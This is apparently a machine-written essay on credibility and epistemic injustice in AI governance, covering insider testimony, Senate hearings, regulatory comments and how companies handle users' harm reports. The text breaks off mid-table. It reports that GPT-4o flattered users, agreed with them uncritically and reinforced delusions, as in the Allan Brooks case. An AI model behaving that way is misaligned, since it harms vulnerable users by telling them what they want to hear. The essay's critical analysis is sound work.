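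In *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, Davis (2016) argues that positive stereotypes can wrong the person who benefits from them. As the Center for the Humanities' profile *Emmalon Davis* summarises the argument, people at mostly white universities often assume that students and academics of colour are experts on everything to do with race, which pushes them into particular kinds of research and teaching. In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, Lackey gives the example of a black man whom others treat as an authority on drugs simply because he is black. Such cases suggest that Fricker's denial was too broad, but they depend on a stereotype that demeans or confines people, whereas assuming that AI engineers know about AI does not demean them.

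A complaint against AI companies needs a different victim, someone who loses out when hearers believe insiders too much. *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (Medina, 2011) offers a way to find one. Medina agrees that credibility isn't scarce but thinks judgements about it are comparative, so an excess for one person tends to go with a deficit for another. On this view, the jurors' readiness to believe Mayella Ewell and their refusal to believe Tom Robinson were parts of a single judgement.

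Lackey goes further and argues that credibility is sometimes scarce. If two people give contradictory accounts of a sexual encounter and neither could be honestly mistaken, a hearer who believes one must disbelieve the other. But when two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, a hearer can consider both reliable and conclude that one made a mistake.

Disputes about AI include both kinds. A company and an outside researcher who disagree about a model's dangers may both be honest and competent, like the people who disagree about the restaurant. But if a company denies a former employee's account of what managers said at a meeting, listeners may have to decide which of them to believe.

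Lackey also rejects Fricker's rule that hearers should match a speaker's credibility to the evidence. Male scientists could correctly rate their female colleagues as highly reliable but, out of sexism, rate themselves higher still, and so never accept what the women tell them. These men would follow the rule when judging the women but still wrong them. One fix is to apply the rule to everyone in the conversation, including the hearer, and Lackey's own proposal moves in this direction. Staff at an AI company could likewise give an outsider's report the credibility it deserves and still overrule it because they overrate their own judgement.

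Dyck avoids the argument about scarcity by asking who ends up believing the truth. In a computer simulation, between 12 and 48 researchers repeatedly choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact better. They all see one another's reports, and each researcher reports results correctly 85 per cent of the time. Members of a dominant group treat one another as more reliable than that, in some runs as infallible, and so overreact to one another's results. Sometimes unlucky early results lead everyone to abandon the better treatment, and then no one produces the new evidence that could correct the mistake. The community therefore finds the truth less often than it would if everyone judged reliability correctly. When it does find the truth, the dominant group tends to find it first.

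Dyck regards this head start as the injustice, but it seems minor compared with the loss of accuracy, which affects everybody. If AI companies' staff overrate one another's results, the companies are more likely to be wrong about a hazard. The model also assumes that all researchers are equally reliable and have the same information, whereas AI companies know things that outsiders don't, so it shows only what could happen.

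Lackey's closest example to AI concerns expert witnesses. In 1996 an American court tried Audrey Edmunds for the death of a baby in her care. Nobody claimed to have seen her shake the child. Doctors testified that only shaking could cause bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retina and swelling of the brain together. The jury convicted her, and the court sentenced her to 18 years in prison. From 2001, researchers found that illnesses can produce the same three symptoms. Lackey thinks that juries in such cases gave the doctors too much credibility, because no amount of other evidence could have outweighed a single expert. Lackey suggests that religious leaders and company chief executives may also get too much credibility simply because of their social status.

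Still, because the jurors had little reason to doubt what was then standard medical opinion, much of the fault lay with the doctors. Senators who question the head of an AI company are better placed to doubt what they hear, because they know that the company profits from a reassuring answer.

### When the better-informed witness tells you less

Suppose there is an even chance that a model is safe, meaning that it lacks a particular hazard. An insider has full access and nearly always knows whether it is safe, but also has shares in the company and a lawyer who edits public statements. An outsider knows less and has nothing to gain. The percentages in this table are invented.

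| | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Says "safe" when the model is safe | 95% | 80% |
| Says "safe" when the model is unsafe | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that the model is safe, after hearing "safe" | 61% | 73% |
| Chance that the model is unsafe, after hearing "unsafe" | 89% | 78% |

The insider is only about 1.6 times as likely to say "safe" when the model is safe as when it is unsafe (95 divided by 60). The ratio for the outsider is about 2.7. A hearer should therefore find the outsider's "safe" more reassuring, even though the insider knows more. A statement is informative to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different, and this insider would probably have said "safe" even if the model were unsafe.

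An insider's warning, unlike an insider's reassurance, is stronger evidence than an outsider's. The insider calls 40 per cent of unsafe models unsafe but only 5 per cent of safe ones, so a warning is 8 times as likely when the model is unsafe, compared with 3.5 times for the outsider. A hearer who discounts everything that company staff say therefore also makes a mistake, and a worse one when the staff are worried.

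On these figures, a hearer who assumes that the insider would call only 19 per cent of unsafe models safe gives the insider excess credibility. The hearer will use a ratio of 5 and put the chance that the model is safe at 83 per cent, which is 22 percentage points more than the insider's word supports. The hearer may have been too impressed by a job title or may have forgotten about the insider's shares. Even on Lackey's account, this excess is a testimonial injustice only if it comes from prejudice.

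Real companies may be much more candid than this imaginary insider. If the insider called only 36 per cent of unsafe models safe, perhaps because inspectors often caught false statements, the insider's reassurance would be as strong as the outsider's as evidence of safety. If the share were lower still, the insider's extra knowledge would make their reassurance the stronger evidence. The case for trusting insiders therefore depends on how often they give false reassurance, which is much harder for the public to find out than how much they know.

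### Who testified to the Senate

Research on companies and AI policy rarely measures credibility directly. Much of it measures presence, meaning who attended meetings or submitted comments. Some of it looks for influence, meaning whether a company's words or actions changed officials' decisions. A company can have influence without excess credibility, because its advice may be good or a senator may want its new data centre. To show excess credibility, a study would have to compare how much officials believed a company with how much they should have.

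Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, with these affiliations:

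| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Industry had a large presence, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. Eight of the 21 witnesses (38 per cent) belonged to the industry alone, and three of those eight ran start-ups and spoke at a hearing on election deepfakes. Another three witnesses had ties both inside and outside the industry, and counting them brings the share to just over half. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so a tie to the industry is a poor guide to what a witness said.

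Leach also grouped the testimony into themes and found three ideas that executives put forward and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies building it serve American values. In one case, a senator seems to have believed more than an executive had claimed. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification, although he may just have been speaking loosely.

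Other quotations are weaker evidence that senators got their ideas from companies. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. One of the largest claims about benefits, a value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had also signed the call for a pause. A selection of quotations cannot show whether witnesses changed senators' minds, but a study of what senators believed before and after each hearing could.

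### What companies write to regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads officials to put its interests above the public's. In one form, information capture, companies gain influence by supplying more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the written comments that American agencies invite when considering new rules. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, then used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited.

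In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, including companies, civil society groups and universities.

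This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence, at least through public comments. It doesn't rule out excess credibility, which could even be a cause. Tran and colleagues suggest that commenters who cite little may rely on assertion or their own authority, and a company that expects officials to believe it has less reason to cite evidence. But a company can supply useful evidence without citing anything, for example by describing how its own product failed. The study also left out supplementary attachments, some of which contained research papers.

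To show that regulators give industry too much credibility, researchers would need to know what regulators did after receiving the comments. Earlier work on other subjects, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, suggests that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they made no change to the binding text. If AI regulators followed businesses more than universities despite getting less evidence from them, possible explanations would include excess credibility and lobbying. Tran and colleagues could not test this because many of the proposals have not led to rules.

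Consultations in three countries show that participation in AI policy can differ widely from influence over it. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared calls for public comment on AI in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments and firms sent 9 per cent. In Australia, firms sent 24 per cent of the submissions that the government published. Academics dominated in Colombia, where the public had just over a week to respond.

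There was little sign that comments from ordinary people changed the outcome. The American agency reported that it had asked for comments but did not explain how they had affected its conclusions. Colombia issued its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. Australia explained how it was responding to particular concerns and set up a temporary group of experts, yet Aaronson and Moreno rate none of the three governments as responsive. Their study doesn't compare how officials treated firms and individuals, so it cannot show that officials believed firms more. But Colombia consulted academics and industry leaders before it asked the public, and a count of public comments would miss any influence those groups had at that stage.

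### "The builders" and the public

Interviews can reveal some of these private dealings. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, the selective release of information in nine, and the status of people in the industry in seven.

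Believing insiders because of their status comes closest to credibility excess. One interviewee said executives dismissed outside experts as "old" and presented "the builders" as understanding AI too well to fear it. Another said politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Someone who believes an executive because of that status gives them more credibility than the evidence supports. The idea that only builders understand AI could even become a prejudice against everyone else if officials kept believing it after non-builders had repeatedly been right.

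But these are impressions, and the interviews record how often experts raised a subject, not how often it happened. A former congressional staffer recalled that witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange had mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer. That is a reason to question such witnesses carefully rather than ignore them. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. The interviews also took place before any of the governments discussed had begun to enforce rules on general-purpose AI, so they are a poor guide to how officials behave at the end of 2026.

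Ordinary Americans show few signs of trusting AI companies too much. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an online survey of 51,993 people in late 2025. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. Someone may not want a company to make these decisions and still believe what it says about its tests. But the result makes it less likely that the public generally believes AI companies too much, and gives researchers more reason to look for excessive belief among officials, journalists and investors.

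### Insiders who warn

Some of the insiders who spoke to the Senate were critics. The speakers at the last of the six hearings, "Insiders' Perspectives", included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru.

Saunders had also signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share this with governments, which left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. It asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns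 anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI's staff had a particular reason to ask for this. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed the letter, had refused to sign the agreement, although the shares made up most of his wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released former employees from the promise.

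Terms like these can give excess credibility to the people who still speak, even when hearers are not prejudiced. Suppose that 20 people leave a company, eight of whom think its models are dangerous. If the agreement silences six of the eight and the other twelve talk freely, the public hears twelve reassuring voices out of fourteen, or 86 per cent instead of 60. Hearers who knew about the agreement could allow for the missing voices, but if it is secret, they cannot tell that anyone is missing. Lackey thinks that hearers are responsible for the evidence they should have had as well as the evidence they have. Nobody could reasonably expect the public to know about a secret clause, so the company is at fault here.

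In the invented figures above, insiders rarely warn without cause, and their warnings are stronger evidence than anything the outsider could say. Former employees may warn without cause more often, since some quarrelled with their managers and others now work for a rival or a campaign group. If a former employee would call 80 per cent of unsafe models unsafe but also 30 per cent of safe ones, someone who hears a warning should be 73 per cent confident that the model is unsafe, rather than 89 per cent.

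Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but a sincere person can still be wrong. If whistleblower laws reduced what people lose by speaking out, more people would give warnings, but each warning would be slightly weaker evidence of the speaker's sincerity.

Executives also sometimes say things that could hurt their companies. Altman told the Senate that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and admitted that OpenAI's systems could not yet do what he hoped for. The admission deserves more weight than the hope, since he had less to gain from it. The fear is harder to judge, because warning that a product could harm the world could put off customers but also advertises how powerful the product is.

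### Have insiders' forecasts earned extra trust?

Company staff also ask people to believe them about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic's staff and American adults expect from AI. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey asked 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Among the staff, 91 per cent expect that by 2030 AI will be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff think it will be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

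The staff may know more. Some of them work with models that nobody outside the company can use, and staff get more out of AI in their jobs. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff and 26 per cent of the public say it cuts the time for some task to a quarter or less. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before also gives the staff's optimism some outside support.

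However, people who expect rapid progress are presumably more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so many of the staff may have held these views before they saw any private evidence. They may also be generalising from their own work, much of which is programming, a task that AI does unusually well. A company that sells AI gains when investors expect a lot from it, although such forecasts can also prompt governments to regulate.

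The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now and disagree mostly about how fast it will improve. Early access to a model clearly helps staff predict what the public will see in a few months, so they deserve extra trust on that question. It helps less with predictions about 2030, because Anthropic's staff do not yet have access to the models that will exist then.

Shorter-term forecasts could test whether the staff deserve more trust than this. Suppose that Anthropic's staff gave each of ten developments a 90 per cent chance of happening within six months, and the public gave each a 40 per cent chance. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. If seven of the ten developments happened, the staff would score 0.25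 and the public 0.30. If only six happened, the staff would score 0.33 and the public 0.28. Very confident forecasters can therefore do worse than cautious ones even when most of what they predict comes true.

The same exercise could help show whether insiders' forecasts reflect knowledge or enthusiasm. Anthropic could compare forecasts from staff who use its unreleased models with forecasts from staff who don't, such as those in finance or recruitment. It could also ask new employees for forecasts before their first day and again a few months later. If access made forecasts more accurate, outsiders would have a good reason to give extra weight to the staff who had it. If new employees were just as optimistic before they started and no more accurate afterwards, their jobs would add little to the credibility of their predictions.

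## Whether harm reports from users and communities are mere anecdotes

Most people who say that an AI system has harmed them or someone close to them have a story and often a saved conversation, but not an insider's records or a researcher's training. Calling such a story an anecdote can mean that it is weak evidence or that it is no evidence. It is nearly always some evidence, but its strength depends on what it is supposed to prove and whether anyone has checked it against the company's records.

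### What a single report can show

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, as her mother, Laura Reiley, recounts in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She later died. The account shows that someone can confide in a chatbot while hiding the same thoughts from everyone who could have come to help. It also shows step by step how this can happen, which helps researchers decide what to look for, since they may not know to ask about it until they hear such a story.

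Reiley's account cannot show how many other people do the same. It also cannot show what caused the death, because Rottenberg was already suffering from anxiety, poor sleep and depression. Without ChatGPT, she might have told a person instead, or nobody.

A saved conversation proves that a chatbot gave a particular answer. If no user should ever get that answer, it also proves a fault in the product. It does not usually prove that the answer hurt anyone, but sometimes the answer is itself the harm. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for example, could show without statistics that ChatGPT had falsely called him a murderer.

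### The missing denominator

To find out how common a harm is, researchers have to divide the number of people harmed by the number who used the product. Reports give a rough idea of how many people were harmed, but don't show how many used the product.

A count of suicides among chatbot users can be badly misleading. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they resembled the rest of the world and the chatbot had no effect on them, roughly 70,000 would die by suicide each year. A few dozen lawsuits about such deaths therefore cannot show that ChatGPT increases the risk, or that it is safe. A one per cent increase would mean about 700 extra deaths a year, and many of the families might never connect them with a chatbot.

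A company's logs contain much of the information that harm reports lack. They show how many people use the product, how many have conversations like the one in a report, and which version of the model answered. Companies also often test an update on a random sample of users before releasing it to everyone, so they can fairly compare people who got the new version with people who didn't. No outsider can reproduce that comparison. But the logs don't show what happened to a user who stopped writing. To learn that, researchers would have to link conversations to medical records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

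### How drug regulators use reports

Drug regulators have the same difficulty, because they receive reports from patients and doctors without knowing how many people took each drug. They therefore compare the reports on one drug with the reports on others. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed one way to do this with the British database of suspected side effects. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of reports on one drug that mention a certain event, divided by the same share for other drugs.

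Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Reports mentioning the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| All other products | 60 | 9,000 | 0.67% |

The ratio is 4 divided by 0.67, which is 6. A signal, meaning a possible hazard that deserves investigation, usually requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the event were equally common in all reports. In that case the product would have about 10 of the 100 mentions instead of 40. The chi-squared value is about 101, so this example easily meets all three requirements.

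Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 new drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70 per cent were known side effects, which suggests that the method can find real ones. Another 13 per cent were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17 per cent needed more investigation.

The ratio is easy to distort. Suppose newspapers write about the event, and 40 more people who had already experienced it decide to report it. The event now appears in 80 of the product's 1,040 reports, and the ratio rises from 6 to 11.5 although the product is no more dangerous than before. Lawsuits can have the same effect, as *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* points out. Duplicates can also inflate the ratio, as when a patient and a manufacturer report the same case. If 20 of the original 40 reports were duplicates, the true ratio would be about 3.

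Unrelated complaints can also hide a real hazard. If 3,000 customers write in about their bills, the 40 mentions become one per cent of 4,000 reports, and the ratio falls to 1.5, below the threshold. This would be a serious problem for chatbots, because people complain to AI companies about many other things.

Even an undistorted ratio does not prove cause. The US drug regulator, the FDA, accepts reports without proof that the drug was responsible, and warns that they cannot be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. For example, people who take antidepressants are already more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts, and *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* adds that people may report striking effects such as suicidal behaviour more readily than less noticeable ones. Both problems apply to chatbots,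 because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already in distress, and may report striking harms more readily than subtle ones.

### Two alarms that ended differently

In November 1975 a mother in Old Lyme, Connecticut, told the state health department that 12 local children had what their doctors called juvenile rheumatoid arthritis. This was far too many cases of a rare disease for a town of about 5,000 people. Another mother told doctors at Yale University about a similar cluster. Allen Steere and colleagues at Yale searched the area and found 51 people with the same kind of arthritis, some of whom remembered an unusual rash. They had a disease that American doctors had not recognised, now called Lyme disease. In 1982 scientists published the discovery of the bacterium that causes it, which ticks carry.

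The mothers had no medical training, but they knew roughly how big the town was, so they could estimate how common the illness was. Each child's diagnosis had seemed reasonable to the doctor who made it, and only someone who compared the cases could see that something was wrong. An AI company that answers complaints one at a time could miss a pattern in the same way.

Some patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or weight loss reported suicidal thoughts, and the drugs came to carry a warning about them. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026) traces the concern to July 2023 and says the warning was reversed after an analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 participants. The alarm was false, but the patients may have described their thoughts accurately and been wrong only about the cause. Regulators were still right to investigate, because nobody could tell from the reports alone whether the drugs were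 responsible.

### Chatbots and mental health: the first reports

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In a review published that May, OpenAI said some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it and the company's tests, none of which yet measured flattery, looked good. It later called this decision wrong. OpenAI had chosen the expert testers itself, so there is no reason to suspect it was prejudiced against them.

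Around the same time, users and relatives began to describe people who had become delusional during long conversations with ChatGPT. *Wired* later obtained 200 complaints about ChatGPT to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but at least seven (3.5 per cent) alleged delusions, paranoia or a similar crisis. Without the same figure for other products, nobody can tell whether that share is unusually high.

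The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, shows more clearly how OpenAI handled an individual report. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. When he realised that he hadn't, he wrote to the company. He told the *New York Times* that the first replies were formulaic. A later reply acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the conversation with automated classifiers that OpenAI had helped to develop and publish. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, more than 85 per cent showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. OpenAI therefore had the conversation and a tool it could have used to check his complaint.

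In early August OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called such failures rare but had not yet published any figures, and said in the same passage that it was still developing tools to better detect distress.

### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines say that OpenAI could automatically block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. They also allege that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content. If so, OpenAI's own system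 had been detecting signs of danger for months.

OpenAI denied in November that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides rely on the same conversations, so their dispute is mainly about whether what ChatGPT wrote contributed to his death.

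On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. It admitted that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that some content had got through because the software underestimated its severity. These admissions confirm two weaknesses that families had described, though they don't settle what happened to Adam.

A week later, OpenAI set out a plan for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently. OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September. The same month, the FTC opened an inquiry into how chatbot companies measure harm to children and teenagers, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*.

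### OpenAI's estimates of affected users

OpenAI supplied part of the denominator in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. It estimated how many people show certain signs in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
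| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once.

OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, since such conversations are rare and hard to detect. When cases are this rare, even a small error rate can make many of the flags wrong. Suppose 0.05 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier catches four-fifths of them but wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 0.07 per cent of users in total, and more than two in five of those flags will be mistakes.

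The figures also do not establish cause. Many people have suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of the 1.2 million may have felt better after talking to one. To learn more about cause, OpenAI could check whether signs of delusion became more common among users who received the April update than among those who did not, and publish the result.

OpenAI's tests of the model more clearly support the people who had complained. The company wrote more than 1,000 conversations about mental health and scored how often the model responded as it should. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 did so only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the new version. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the model did much better in ordinary use, and the clinicians who reviewed its responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. But 27 per cent is a poor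 score for the default model several months after the first public reports.

The same document says OpenAI, which had long tested for suicide and self-harm, would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests. People who reported delusions had therefore described a hazard that the company's routine tests had not covered.

### What has changed since

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of how many users show these signs, but it has kept changing the product. In May it began letting adults name a friend or relative whom it may notify in a crisis (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections and can alert parents.

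OpenAI's first published figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT show that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and that fewer than two per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is a poor measure of harm, because the teenagers most at risk are probably among the heaviest users. If 20 million teenagers used ChatGPT, one per cent of them would be 200,000 people.

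On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published a less favourable test, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after the accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts.

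OpenAI could resolve most of this disagreement by asking the testers for the account names and publishing the times, since its records should show when each account was linked and whether the system detected anything. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who has just switched on the alerts might wrongly assume they are working.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often alerts fail in real families. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists other things that only OpenAI can find out, including how many families have linked their accounts and how well the company identifies teenagers who give a false age.

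The lawsuits have multiplied. A California court grouped Raine with other cases from around the state. Lawyers expected the total to grow from about two dozen to at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In October eight states sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and of misleading consumers about its safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users. The number of lawsuits, like the number of drug reports, rises with publicity, so it is a poor measure of how much harm ChatGPT does.

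### Did OpenAI dismiss the reports?

According to its own documents, OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, admitted faults in August, and by October had measured the problem and changed both its model and its tests. This record does not support the accusation that it simply ignored people.

OpenAI was slow to treat people's accounts as evidence. It overrode its testers in April, sent Brooks standard replies, and called failures rare before it had published any measurements. It announced its largest changes after the Raines sued. This timing could mean that OpenAI responds to lawsuits more readily than to complaints, but the work with clinicians must have taken time, and some of it may have begun before the lawsuit.

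The public still doesn't know what staff privately thought of the reports. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that tracks corporate wrongdoing, summarises seven lawsuits from November 2025 whose plaintiffs say OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. The company's internal messages may show whether this is true, if the courts order their release. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. That is fair for the cause of each death, but delaying an investigation of the product until the trials are over would be unreasonable.

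### Data workers in Kenya

Some reports come from communities rather than individual users. In January 2023 *Time* magazine revealed that OpenAI had relied on Kenyan workers to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which helped a filter learn to recognise such material. A contractor, Sama, paid the workers less than two dollars an hour. All four who spoke to the magazine said that the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed part of their account, saying workers could see therapists individually as well as in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty. Several former workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

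Only about three dozen people did this work, and that number was easy to find. Even if the four workers who spoke to a journalist were the only ones who suffered, that is about 11 per cent. They were not a random sample, but that does not affect this minimum. Sama or OpenAI could have asked all the others within a few days whether they had suffered too.

The cause was also easier to identify than in the chatbot cases. The workers read the material because it was their job, whereas a lonely person might choose a chatbot because they were already upset. Some workers may have had earlier troubles, but a company could have checked whether these explained the harm by comparing them with Sama employees who labelled harmless text.

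OpenAI's statement suggests that it relied on Sama's assurance about working conditions, which the workers disputed. This does not prove prejudice, since companies normally expect contractors to keep their promises. But Sama had a commercial interest in saying conditions were good, and it was the workers who knew whether the counselling helped. If OpenAI took Sama's word because it assumed poor workers exaggerate, it did them a testimonial injustice. If it never thought to ask them, it was careless, and if prejudice was the reason, it may also have committed pre-emptive testimonial injustice.

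### When is it wrong to dismiss a report?

A company does nobody an injustice when it declines to conclude from one report that its chatbot causes psychosis. The alarm over GLP-1 drugs shows why it should wait for better evidence. The same standard should apply to reassurance, so a company should not call a harm rare if it cannot yet measure it.

Dismissing a report is testimonial injustice when the hearer gives it too little weight because of a prejudice about the person who made it. People who report delusions are especially vulnerable to this. *Epistemic Injustice in Psychiatry* (Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, 2017) argues that hearers often disbelieve people with a mental disorder because they assume such people are generally irrational or unreliable. To explain what the chatbot did, someone like Brooks has to admit that he believed something absurd, which may make him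 seem less credible. Hearers may have some reason to doubt the memory of a person who has recently been delusional, but they have little reason to doubt a saved conversation, and none if they can compare it with the company's own copy.

A company can also be at fault for ignoring reports when it has no prejudice against the people making them. Under Lani Watson's account of epistemic rights, Purdue had a duty to look for evidence it did not have, and that reasoning applies well to harm reports. The duty should be stronger when the harm is serious, the report is easy to check and several people independently describe the same thing. Suppose each of 100 reports has a one per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects 10,000 users. Most will lead nowhere, but a company that ignores them all will, on average, leave one such fault in place.

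A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot investigate every complaint thoroughly, but it can sort complaints by subject, investigate a sample, and set a threshold at which someone has to look at the rest, as drug regulators do. OpenAI handled Brooks's report badly by this standard. The harm he described was serious, he had a full record of it, and tools existed to analyse that record. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI was prejudiced against him, so the failing was more likely indifference, a vice Baird and Calvard call insouciance.

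### Where people can report harm in 2026

A patient who suspects that a drug has harmed them can tell the FDA directly through a programme called MedWatch. If they tell the manufacturer instead, it has to pass the report on as regulations require, according to CU Anschutz's *FDA Aderse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*. Either way, the report ends up in a public database where researchers can compare it with others. People harmed by AI have several places to go, but none of them works like this:

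| Channel | Who can use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The company's report button or support address | Any user | The company decides what to do and whether anyone else hears of it |
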